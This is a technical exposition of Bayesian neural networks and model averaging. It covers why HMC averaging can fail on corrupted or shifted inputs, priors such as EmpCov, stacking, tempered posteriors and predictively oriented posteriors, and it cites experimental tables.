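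Averaging can also help small networks. In a regression on airfoil noise with three hidden layers of 16 units, a single chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 separately trained networks and took less time. Prediction remains computationally demanding because every sampled network must process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can be up to 1,000 times as demanding as using one network, even when the work is spread over several processors. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training.

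## Tests on data unlike the training data

Two methods can forecast equally well on held-out data but differ greatly on data from another source. Training data usually determine some combinations of a model's parameters and leave others free. The free combinations don't affect forecasts for inputs like the training data, so tests on such inputs don't show how a method handles them. They can affect forecasts for other inputs, and then the result depends on the prior.

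Suppose every patient in a trial took 10 mg of a drug. A regression predicts the outcome as a baseline plus an effect for each 10 mg, and in the data the two add up to 2. Any split between them gives the same forecast for a patient on 10 mg. For a patient on 20 mg, the forecast is 2 plus the drug's effect, which the data don't determine. The mean forecast is 3 if both coefficients have a prior of $N(0,1)$, but 2.2 if the baseline's prior variance is 9 instead of 1.

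Neural networks have many more free combinations of weights, and their effects are harder to see. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) gives examples of two-layer networks in which different candidate values of the inner weights produce different predictive distributions. The uncertainty of the averaged forecast then depends on several peaks of the posterior and on how much influence the prior gives each peak.

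### Corrupted photographs

Averaging can do worse than a point estimate on data unlike the training data, even when it does better on familiar data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared an average over HMC samples of a ResNet-20 with a single MAP network. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate. On the most heavily pixelated versions of the images, it classified 44 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the MAP network. Pixelation changes the images but not their correct labels, so this is covariate shift.

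They then ran HMC on smaller networks, including one with two hidden layers of 256 units that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The table gives this network's accuracy in per cent on clean digits and on six kinds of corrupted digits.

| Method | Clean | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Rescaled | Outlines only | Motion blur | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5 | 50.6 | 70.6 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 34.1 |
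| Variational Gaussian with independent weights | 97.9 | 68.9 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 69.5 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 34.8 |

The three methods are within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on clean digits. HMC is 27 points behind MAP on digits with Gaussian noise and 28 points behind on brightened digits. Each HMC run used one chain and kept 90 samples. The small number of samples doesn't explain the result, because HMC's accuracy on brightened digits was still only 23.4 per cent with 1,200 samples.

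The failure also occurred when the test images came from a different dataset. On photographs of house numbers, a convolutional network trained on MNIST was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate with HMC than with MAP. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, HMC did better than MAP but worse than a deep ensemble of ten networks. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but did not significantly improve average performance on corrupted digits.

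The results were less one-sided for predicted probabilities than for accuracy. For the small network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC had a better log loss than MAP on average, but a much worse one than the deep ensemble at high levels of corruption. With the heaviest pixelation, HMC also had worse log loss and calibration than MAP.

### Pixels that are always black

The corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. Let $w$ be the weight that connects such a pixel to a unit in the first layer, and let $W'$ be all the other weights. The network always multiplies $w$ by 0 during training, so the likelihood depends only on $W'$. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

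$$p(w,W'\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid W')\,p(W')\,p(w)$$

The right-hand side is the product of a factor that contains only $W'$ and a factor that contains only $w$. The posterior for $w$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many images the training set contains. The MAP estimate of $w$ is the peak of the prior, which is 0 for the usual Gaussian.

A grey or white corner pixel in a test image doesn't affect the MAP network's output, because that network multiplies the pixel by 0, but each network sampled from the posterior multiplies it by a random number.

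Those random contributions don't cancel when the network is nonlinear. Suppose a network predicts $\max(0,\,x_1+wx_2)$, $x_2$ was always 0 in training, and $w$ has a standard normal prior. The table gives the predictions at $x_1=1$ as $x_2$ grows.

| Value of $x_2$ | MAP prediction | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.51 |

In a linear model, positive and negative values of $w$ would balance, so the average would stay at 1 and the forecast would only widen. Here the maximum cuts off the negative results, so the average rises.

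For classifiers with ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, Izmailov and colleagues show that a very bright corner pixel outweighs everything else, so the class that a typical sampled network predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image.

### Inputs that vary together

Pixels that aren't always black can cause the same problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. The data then constrain only the sum of their weights, $w_1+w_2$. The difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior distribution, and the MAP estimate sets it to 0. If corruption makes the two pixels differ by $d$, the unit's input changes by $d(w_1-w_2)/2$, which varies randomly across the sampled networks but is 0 for the MAP network.

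The same holds for any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data. Rotating the input axes doesn't change a prior made of independent Gaussians with equal variance. A suitable rotation turns the weighted sum into a single input that is always 0, and the argument for black pixels then applies.

Convolutional networks slide the same small filter over the whole image, so a black corner does not by itself leave a weight undetermined by the training data. The argument applies instead to the patches that the filter covers. If some combination of pixels is constant across all the patches in the training images, the matching combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution.

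Izmailov and colleagues checked this by finding the directions in which the MNIST images vary most and least. Along the directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights had nearly the same spread as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to 0. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions of least variation barely affected the MAP network but made the HMC average much less accurate. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two methods were about equally robust.

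This also explains why some corruptions did more damage than others. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, including those that were constant in the training data. HMC performed best on corruptions such as shifts and rotations, which leave a digit's patches mostly unchanged.

A small training set can leave some combinations of inputs constant by chance. With 50 MNIST images, HMC was 53.4 per cent accurate and MAP was 66.4 per cent accurate. With 100 images, HMC reached 65.4 per cent and MAP 74.3 per cent, and with 1,000 both reached about 90 per cent. Averaging helped most with scarce data in the coin and Gaussian examples, but here scarce data made it worse than a point estimate because the average depended more on a poor prior.

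More data narrow the posterior only in directions that affect the fit. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) describes an extreme case in graph neural networks, which make predictions from network-structured data. The study used a variational posterior for the output layer's weights. As the training set grew, the predictions became more accurate and less uncertain, but the posterior for the weights widened towards its standard normal prior. The paper's explanation is that the network learned features that depend less on the uncertain weights. A wide posterior over the weights can therefore be harmless on data like the training data, and its width alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecasts are.

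### Priors that narrow the unused directions

If the problem is that some weights keep too wide a prior, a narrower prior in those directions should help. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance:

$$p(w)=N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. If the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$ along one of their principal directions, the weights have prior variance $\alpha\sigma^2+\varepsilon$ in that direction. In directions where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so every sampled network nearly ignores those directions, as the MAP network does. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

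EmpCov improved accuracy under most corruptions for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent. Under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, accuracy rose from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent.

That prior didn't help much when fog or extra brightness lightened the whole digit image. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. If that sum is negative, brightening can push the output below 0 everywhere, so the ReLU units output 0. Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to 0. With it, the convolutional network matched or beat MAP on every MNIST corruption except impulse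 noise and images reduced to outlines.

Changing the shape of the prior without taking the inputs into account was less effective. Laplace, Student-t and other alternatives to the Gaussian did better on some corruptions, but none matched MAP on all of them.

EmpCov's design also creates a weakness. In one experiment, ten pixels in each training image revealed the correct digit, but the same pixels carried no signal in the test images. These pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. In the fully connected network, accuracy was 87.0 per cent with EmpCov, 90.8 with the ordinary Gaussian prior and 88.7 with MAP. In the convolutional network, HMC with either prior reached about 64 per cent, well above MAP's 48.6 but below the deep ensemble's 73.0. Averaging can therefore help or hurt depending on the kind of shift.

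### Why the failure does not refute the theorem

The theorem holds at each test input separately, so it also covers pixelated images if its three conditions hold. The MAP network is in the model class and handles the corrupted images fairly well. The HMC samples may not cover the whole posterior, but by Bayes' rule an exact posterior would also have random weights on constant inputs.

The prior is the misspecified part of the model. An independent Gaussian prior on each weight implies that a bright corner in an image should change the network's output by a large and unpredictable amount, which is implausible for handwritten digits. If it were true, the averaged forecast's greater uncertainty would be justified, and the MAP network would be overconfident.

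Suppose a regression has a noise variance of 1 and one input that was always 0 in training. The weight on this input has a standard normal prior, and the other coefficients are known. For a new case where the input is 3, the plug-in forecast has variance 1 and the averaged forecast has variance 10. The table gives the expected KL divergence from the truth in nats.

| True weight | MAP plug-in | Averaged forecast |
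|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the prior | 4.50 | 1.15 |
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Averaging increases the log loss by 0.70 nats if the input doesn't matter and reduces it by 3.35 nats if the prior is right. Averaging is therefore the better of the two forecasts if the probability that the weight came from the prior is above about 17 per cent. A prior that includes both possibilities would give the best forecast.

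The MAP estimate also depends on the prior, but only on where it peaks. It does well on corrupted images because the usual prior peaks at 0, which is a sensible weight for an irrelevant pixel. Ordinary training without a weight penalty was also fairly robust, because it usually starts from small weights and never changes those on constant inputs. When Izmailov and colleagues started training from larger weights, accuracy fell on most corruptions.

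This failure is the opposite of what happens when the model class is wrong. In Minka's example of the three circles, the posterior concentrated on a single circle when a vote among all three would have been better. In the corrupted-image case, the posterior never concentrates in some directions, although a narrower posterior would predict better. More data of the same kind strengthens the concentration in Minka's example but leaves the weights on constant inputs as uncertain as before. The posterior over those weights would narrow only with training images in which those inputs vary.

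Whether a prior should be narrow or wide in a direction where the training inputs don't vary depends on what the input means. A black corner probably has nothing to do with which digit an image shows, but the dose of a drug probably matters even if every patient in the trial took the same amount. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses cases like the drug dose, where a variable is fixed in training but takes a new value in the test data. It proposes a prior that adapts to the new input, so that the forecast becomes more uncertain as the input moves away from the training data. It reports better accuracy and calibration under covariate shift than existing methods. EmpCov instead makes the forecast less sensitive to such inputs, so it would do harm in the drug example, and the adaptive prior would do harm in the digit example.

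Sommer and Rügamer defend independent Gaussian priors as a reasonable choice for neural networks, citing recent work in which networks with such priors predicted very well. That work is good evidence for data like the training data. Only one experiment in their table of results from the literature involves data unlike the training data, and it measures whether a language model can recognise such data, not how well it predicts them.

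### Approximations with too little spread

Deep ensembles don't share HMC's weakness on corrupted images, because they average MAP networks, each of which is nearly unaffected by the constant directions. Variational Gaussians with independent weights also avoid part of this weakness, because they underestimate the uncertainty in unconstrained combinations of weights, as in the earlier regression with 100 identical inputs. This underestimate helps on noisy digits, since the missing uncertainty came from a prior that nobody believes.

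The same narrowness can lead to very poor predictions on other data. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods on a small regression dataset about energy use. In one version of the test, the training and test data covered the same range, and in the other, the test data came from a gap in the training data. One of the methods, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. The table gives the mean log loss in nats.

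| Method | Same range | Inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 1.70 | 7.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.24 | 4.4 |
| Ensemble of SWAG posteriors | 2.14 | 3.1 |
| Variational Gaussian with independent weights | 0.98 | 64.3 |

The variational method was the best of these four on familiar data and by far the worst inside the gap. Results in the gap vary greatly between splits of the data, and the variational method's 95 per cent interval is 64 ± 79, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the failure was severe, and earlier research had also found it.

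Seligmann and colleagues also used the published HMC samples to measure how closely each method's forecasts matched HMC's on CIFAR-10. They measured distance by total variation, which is 0 if two forecasts are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table covers clean images and the mildest level of corruption. The fourth row is an ensemble of variational Gaussians trained with IVON.

| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Log loss, clean | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Log loss, corrupted | Distance from HMC, corrupted |
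|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 92.5 | 0.296 | 87.2 | 0.518 | 0.238 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 0.174 | 90.3 | 0.305 | 0.196 |
| Ensemble of SWAG posteriors | 94.0 | 0.258 | 90.0 | 0.383 | 0.147 |
| Ensemble of IVON posteriors | 88.1 | 0.388 | 84.5 | 0.504 | 0.145 |
| HMC | 90.3 | 0.320 | 83.4 | 0.508 | 0 |

The deep ensemble had the best accuracy and log loss, although the SWAG and IVON ensembles were closer to HMC, so a closer match to the HMC posterior did not reliably improve the forecasts. HMC was also less accurate than a single network, even on clean images, whereas the earlier study of HMC on familiar data found that HMC led by more than 6 points. Seligmann and colleagues trained their single network differently, and it reached 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.4 per cent in the earlier study. HMC's lead over a point estimate evidently depends on how well the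 point estimate is trained.

### Photographs and text from real applications

Artificial corruptions are convenient but may not resemble the changes that a deployed model meets. The WILDS benchmark collects datasets in which the test data come from different places, times or people than the training data. Seligmann and colleagues used six of them:

- animal photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, with 182 species to identify
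- satellite images from different years, with 62 types of building and land use
- microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, with 1,139 genetic treatments
- satellite images of African regions, from which a model estimates the wealth of an area
- online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not, scored on the demographic group for which it does worst
- product reviews by new reviewers, from which a model predicts the star rating

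The first three tasks used pre-trained convolutional networks adapted to the new data. Ensembles, whether of ordinary networks or of approximate posteriors, were more accurate and better calibrated than methods that describe the posterior around one solution. Using approximate posteriors instead of ordinary networks helped only a little. Ensembles were almost always less overconfident than their members, and tended to be underconfident when the members were already well calibrated.

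In the wealth task, the methods were too close to rank. The deep ensemble's forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with measured wealth in either urban or rural areas, whichever it predicted worse. The best method on the public leaderboard was designed for shifts between training and test data, and it scored 0.53.

Ensembles gave no gain on the two text tasks, which used DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members ended up in the same region of the posterior because they all started from the same pre-trained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from shared weights and still gained. A variational Gaussian over the last layer was the most accurate method on both text tasks, but it was no better calibrated than a single network and was significantly more overconfident on the reviews. Because both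 tasks used the same architecture, these results may not hold for other transformers.

Results for the Laplace approximation differ between studies. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found it better calibrated than a single network on five WILDS datasets, and competitive with ensembles, especially on shifted data. Seligmann and colleagues found it well calibrated on the animal photographs but much less accurate than the other methods on the satellite images taken years apart and on the cells. The results may differ because the studies computed forecasts differently. *Laplace Redux* replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights before averaging, whereas Seligmann and colleagues sampled weights from the Gaussian and ran the full network with each sample. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) found that, on film reviews, the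 Laplace approximation did badly with the full network and better with the linear approximation.

Accuracy can also drop on shifted data for reasons unrelated to the posterior. Seligmann and colleagues tried a seventh dataset, in which a model must find tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. Most of the drop came from batch normalisation, which by default rescales test images using averages from the training images. When the network used averages from the test batches instead, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals disappeared.

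### When the rule linking inputs to outcomes changes

In the tests by Mittal and colleagues, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed as well, so the model class was wrong. They trained amortised estimators on datasets simulated from one kind of regression and applied them to datasets from another. For example, they applied an estimator that fits neural networks to data from a straight line, and one that fits straight lines to data from a neural network. In a third test, the data came from smooth random curves. Each problem had one input.

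The estimators that don't need simulated parameters could also be trained directly on the new kind of data while keeping the old model. The table gives the squared error of the average prediction for each kind of training.

| Estimator and training data | Straight-line data, network model | Network data, straight-line model | Smooth curves, network model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, simulated from the model | 0.399 | 1.525 | 0.027 |
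| MLE, new kind of data | 0.382 | 1.227 | 0.002 |
| MAP, simulated from the model | 0.267 | 1.541 | 0.025 |
| MAP, new kind of data | 0.263 | 1.225 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian with reverse KL, simulated from the model | 0.284 | 1.695 | 0.052 |
| Gaussian with reverse KL, new kind of data | 0.277 | 1.221 | 0.029 |
| Flow with reverse KL, simulated from the model | 0.276 | 1.445 | 0.045 |
| Flow with reverse KL, new kind of data | 0.269 | 1.220 | 0.026 |

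When the model was a straight line, training on the new kind of data brought all four estimators to an error of about 1.22, which is probably close to the best a straight line can do. Their errors had earlier ranged from 1.445 to 1.695. Those differences therefore came mostly from applying the networks to unfamiliar datasets, and they are weak evidence about whether averaging or a point estimate works better when the model is wrong.

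On the smooth curves, the MLE had the lowest error after training on the new data. An error of 0.002 means these data contained almost no noise, whereas the model assumes a noise variance of 0.25. The model therefore gives each observation too little weight and the prior too much. The MLE of the regression curve doesn't depend on the prior or the assumed noise level, which probably explains its advantage.

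Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) note in *BayesFlow 2* that a converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly, whereas an amortised estimator can drift away from that posterior on data unlike its simulations. The estimator's output may then not correspond to any Bayesian update. A bad forecast from an amortised posterior on unfamiliar data is thus weak evidence against averaging. Hülskamp and colleagues saw the same drift in PFNs when they enlarged the features of their simulated datasets.

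Mittal and colleagues also applied their estimators, without further training, to 22 real datasets from OpenML, a public collection. Nine were regression problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete, and 13 were two-class classification problems, such as identifying bad credit risks. The table gives the average results for five of the eleven estimators. The diffusion sampler learns from the formula for the posterior instead of from simulated parameters.

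| Estimator | Linear regression, squared error | Nonlinear regression, squared error | Linear classification, accuracy (%) | Nonlinear classification, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 7.19 | 7.88 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| MAP | 7.18 | 7.71 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Gaussian, reverse KL | 7.68 | 7.80 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Flow, both directions of KL | 7.48 | 9.76 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Diffusion sampler | 6.09 | 12.36 | 82.9 | 74.9 |

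No estimator was best on every task. The diffusion sampler had the best results of all eleven estimators for linear models, although it had done worse than the point estimates on the simulated linear regressions with 100 inputs. It was the worst of the five in the table for nonlinear models, where the MAP was best for regression and the flow was best for classification. The point estimates were never far from the best. Some of the differences between estimators are well within the variation between random seeds, which was about 1.3 for the MAP's error in nonlinear regression and 3 to 4 points for the MLE's accuracy.

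### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting on them

A forecaster may want to know when an input is unfamiliar, for instance to pass it to a human expert, even if no method predicts well on it. Averaging can help because the sampled networks tend to disagree about inputs that the training data cover poorly.

Duffield and colleagues measure disagreement among the networks by splitting a forecast's total uncertainty into two parts. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast, which is its expected log loss if it were correct. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' forecasts. The difference is the epistemic uncertainty, which is large when the networks disagree.

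For example, suppose two networks each give an event a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives the event a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, their average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.693 nats, but now 0.637 nats are epistemic. A single network that forecasts 0.5 can't distinguish these cases.

Duffield and colleagues tested this in the Llama 3 experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite. They adapted the language model's last attention layer to English scientific textbooks, once with ordinary training and once with ten parallel chains of stochastic-gradient MCMC, taking one sample from each chain. They then asked the models to complete 100 scientific statements in English and the same statements in Samoan, which was unfamiliar. The detection score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement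 gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Uncertainty measure | Detection score | Log loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without further training | total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary training | total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Average over ten chains | total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Average over ten chains | epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |

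Sampling raised the detection score from 0.80 to 0.95. Averaging the forecasts accounted for two thirds of the gain, bringing the score for total uncertainty to 0.90, and the rest came from comparing the networks with each other. But sampling made the forecasts worse on English, the familiar language. These scores don't measure how well the models predicted the Samoan words, so the experiment supports using sampling to recognise unfamiliar text, but not to predict it. The gain also required several chains. Samples from a single chain didn't improve the epistemic measure, probably because the chain stayed around one solution.

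Improving predictions on unusual inputs can make those inputs harder to detect. The random weights that spoil HMC's predictions on noisy digits also make its networks disagree about them, which helps flag the digits as unusual. A prior such as EmpCov, which makes every network insensitive to the unused directions, should improve the predictions but reduce this disagreement. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a slightly noisy but recognisable image shouldn't produce much uncertainty. They also point out that deep ensembles do better than a single network at both prediction and detection, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other.

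## Methods that fit the average to the data instead of the parameter

A better prior improved averaging on corrupted images, but it can't compensate for a wrong model class for long, because the data eventually outweigh any prior. The posterior then concentrates on the best single model, even if a mixture would forecast better. Several methods keep the models but choose the weights differently, most often so that the averaged forecast predicts the data well.

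### Stacking

Stacking starts from a finite list of models and finds the mixture that best predicts held-out data. Let $p_k(y_i\mid D_{-i})$ be model $k$'s forecast for observation $i$ after fitting to all the other observations. The weights $w_k$ are non-negative, sum to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid D_{-i})$$

Stacking takes the logarithm of the mixture's predictive density, so models whose errors cancel can share the weight. Leaving out observation $i$ when predicting it stops a flexible model from gaining weight by fitting noise. David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992, and Yuling Yao and colleagues extended it to Bayesian predictive distributions in 2018.

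The earlier forecaster predicts a fair coin using only the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4. After 520 heads in 1,000 flips, Bayes' rule favours 3/4 by about $10^{19}$ to 1, so the Bayesian forecast is 0.75. Stacking gives the hypothesis 3/4 a weight of 0.54, which makes the forecast equal the observed share of heads, 0.52. The Bayesian forecast has an expected loss 0.144 nats above the minimum, compared with 0.0008 nats above it for the stacked forecast.

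In 2003, Bertrand Clarke compared stacking with Bayesian averaging on simulated data whose true model was not among the candidates. Stacking usually predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin, but Bayesian averaging did better in some cases where the candidates could compensate for the missing terms. Bayesian averaging has the advantage when the true model is among the candidates.

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every input, even if one model suits some patients and another suits others. Yao and colleagues later let the weights vary with the input. Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2025) also do this in *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging*, but derive the weights from Bayes' rule. Their prior over models changes with each new input and gives less weight to a model that makes an extreme forecast there. In their example with two logistic curves, one with slope 1 and the other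 steeper, the training inputs give the steeper curve a prior probability of 0.83. At a new input of 1, this falls to 0.53 if the steeper slope is 3 and to 0.14 if it is 5.

The method was more accurate and better calibrated than fixed weights on data that included cancer treatment and credit-card fraud. Slavutsky and colleagues also prove that its expected log loss exceeds that of any rule for picking one model per input by at most a penalty that depends on the weight the method gave to the picked model. That bound holds for any weights, because a mixture's probability is at least any member's weight times that member's probability, so the evidence for these particular weights comes from the tests.

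### Tempering the posterior

Tempering keeps Bayes' rule but raises the likelihood to a power α:

$$p_\alpha(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^\alpha\,p(\theta)$$

A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power before combining it with the prior. A power below 1 reduces the influence of the data and widens the posterior. A power above 1 sharpens it, much like a cold posterior, which also sharpens the prior. With a uniform prior and three heads in three flips, a power of 1/2 lowers the predicted probability of heads on the next flip from 0.80 to 0.71.

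SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's method, chooses a power between 0 and 1 for the likelihood. It predicts the observations one at a time and picks the power with the lowest total loss. The loss at each step is the average log loss of individual parameter values drawn from the posterior, not the log loss of their averaged forecast, which would reward hypercompression. SafeBayes therefore moves the posterior towards the best single model and gives up any reduction in log loss that a mixture could achieve.

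The earlier Gaussian example, with the model class $N(\theta,1)$ and the truth $N(0,\tau^2)$, shows when each direction helps. With a flat prior, the averaged forecast is $N(\bar x,\,1+1/(\alpha n))$, and the variance with the lowest expected loss is $\tau^2(1+1/n)$. Setting the two variances equal gives the best power:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n(\tau^2-1)+\tau^2}$$

If the true variance $\tau^2$ is 1, the best power is 1, as Aitchison's theorem implies. If $\tau^2=4$, the best power is $1/(3n+4)$. If $\tau^2=0.25$, the formula gives a negative number because the forecast is too wide at any power. The best power is then infinite, which gives the plug-in prediction. The table shows the expected KL divergence from the truth, in nats, when $\tau^2=4$.

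| Power α | 10 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.825 | 0.809 |
| 1 (ordinary posterior) | 0.855 | 0.812 | 0.807 |
| 0.1 | 0.253 | 0.691 | 0.794 |
| 1/(3n+4) | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

At any fixed power, the divergence approaches 0.807 nats, the divergence of the best single model. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if the posterior concentrates, the forecasts at all powers between two fixed positive limits approach the plug-in prediction, whether or not the model is right. They simulated 1,000 Gaussian datasets at each sample size $n$ and tried powers from 0.01 to 100. Above a threshold that shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, changing the power made almost no difference to the forecast.

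Choosing the power by cross-validation was unstable in the same simulations. With little data, it usually chose either 0, which ignores the data, or infinity. The power can still matter in small samples, and it changed forecast accuracy in some datasets of 100 coin flips. McLatchie and colleagues also warn against using the plug-in prediction by default, since it gives heads zero probability when every observed flip was tails. The theorem's conditions do not hold for Bayesian neural networks, so it does not establish how cold posteriors behave there.

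The theorem doesn't cover the last row of the table, because its power shrinks like $1/n$, which keeps the posterior from concentrating. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) found that cross-validation can choose such powers. They simulated a regression with three inputs and fitted a model that left out one of them. The omission doubled the noise variance, which the model assumed to be 1. Minimising the held-out log loss of the averaged forecast gave powers that fell roughly like $1/n$, while SafeBayes and cross-validation on squared error gave powers that settled near a constant. The chosen power therefore depends on whether the criterion rewards the spread of the averaged forecast.

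In this model, the tempered posterior is a single bell curve whatever the power. If the outcomes come equally often from $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, the best tempered forecast is close to $N(0,10)$, which is 0.46 nats from the truth. The best single model is 3.81 nats away, but an equal mixture of two members of the model family matches the true distribution exactly.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

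A predictively oriented (PrO) posterior can take whatever shape gives the best averaged forecast. McLatchie and colleagues, in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, obtain it by moving the logarithm in the minimisation problem that defines the ordinary posterior. In both problems $Q$ is a distribution over parameter values and Π is the prior:

$$\text{Bayes:}\quad\min_Q\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\ln p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

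$$\text{PrO:}\quad\min_Q\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

As data accumulate, the solution to the second problem approaches the best mixture instead of the best single model. The general version allows any proper score in place of log loss and includes a learning rate that sets the influence of the data relative to the prior. Without the KL penalty, the solution tends to concentrate on a few isolated parameter values.

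*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) solves both the Bayesian and PrO problems by starting with many parameter values and shifting them step by step. In the Bayesian problem, each observation shifts θ in proportion to the slope of its log-likelihood. In the PrO problem, that shift is multiplied by $p_\theta(x)/p_Q(x)$, the probability of the observation under θ divided by its probability under the mixture.

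Suppose half the observations are near −3 and half near 3, and the values of θ are split equally between −3 and 3. For θ = 3, the multiplier is 2 for an observation at 3 and about $3\times10^{-8}$ for one at −3, so the observations at −3 have almost no effect and θ stays at 3. Under Bayes' rule, those observations would have their full effect and pull θ towards 0.

Earlier researchers minimised related objectives with variational approximations. Masegosa (2020) used a bound on the averaged forecast's loss that includes a reward for diversity among the models, which helps explain why varied ensembles predict well. Morningstar and colleagues (2022) averaged the forecasts of $m$ random draws before taking the logarithm. With one draw, this gives the Bayesian average of the losses, and with many it approaches the loss of the averaged forecast. For the fair coin and an equal mixture of the hypotheses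 1/4 and 3/4, the expected loss is 0.837 nats with one draw, 0.765 with two and 0.727 with four, approaching a limit of 0.693. McLatchie and colleagues argue that approximating both the objective and the posterior leaves these methods with larger errors than the PrO posterior.

### What the main theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the PrO posterior with a Gibbs posterior, which minimises the members' average score instead of the score of their mixture. With log loss and the usual learning rate, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian one. For large enough samples, the theorem bounds the expected divergence between the averaged forecast and the truth:

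- If the model class is well-specified, the PrO posterior's divergence exceeds the Gibbs posterior's by at most a term of order $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$.
- If some mixture beats the best single model, the PrO posterior's divergence is strictly smaller than the Gibbs posterior's, and is within the same order of the best mixture's.
- If some mixture equals the truth, the PrO posterior's divergence falls to zero at that rate, while the Gibbs posterior stays at the best single model.

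The proof does not give a sufficient sample size, and the rate is slow. The quantity $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$ is 0.22 after 1,000 observations and 0.014 after a million, before multiplying by an unknown constant. In the well-specified Gaussian model, the ordinary posterior predictive is only 0.0005 nats from the truth after 1,000 observations. The bound is an upper limit, so a PrO posterior may do much better than the bound guarantees when the model is correct. For log loss, the rate requires extra conditions.

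### Tests of the PrO posterior

McLatchie and colleagues first tested the linear regressions from their classification of misspecification, with heavy-tailed noise, a switching coefficient, or both. They trained on 500 observations and scored the forecasts on 1,000 others. The PrO posterior placed weight near both values of the switching coefficient, whereas the Gibbs posterior concentrated on one compromise value. The PrO forecasts were clearly better on the test data. Both posteriors used a distance between distributions instead of log loss, so this test does not measure how much the PrO posterior improves on ordinary Bayesian averaging.

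One classification test compared the PrO posterior with the ordinary posterior. Points fell uniformly in a square centred on the origin. All points in the top-left quadrant had label 0, all points in the bottom-right had label 1, and labels in the other two were 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best single logistic regression has an expected loss of about 0.47 nats. An equal mixture of two very steep ones, with a vertical and a horizontal boundary, gets close to the minimum of 0.35, because the two agree in the top-left and bottom-right quadrants and average to a probability of 1/2 in the others. With 1,000 observations, the PrO posterior recovered this mixture, while the ordinary posterior concentrated on a single overconfident model with a diagonal boundary.

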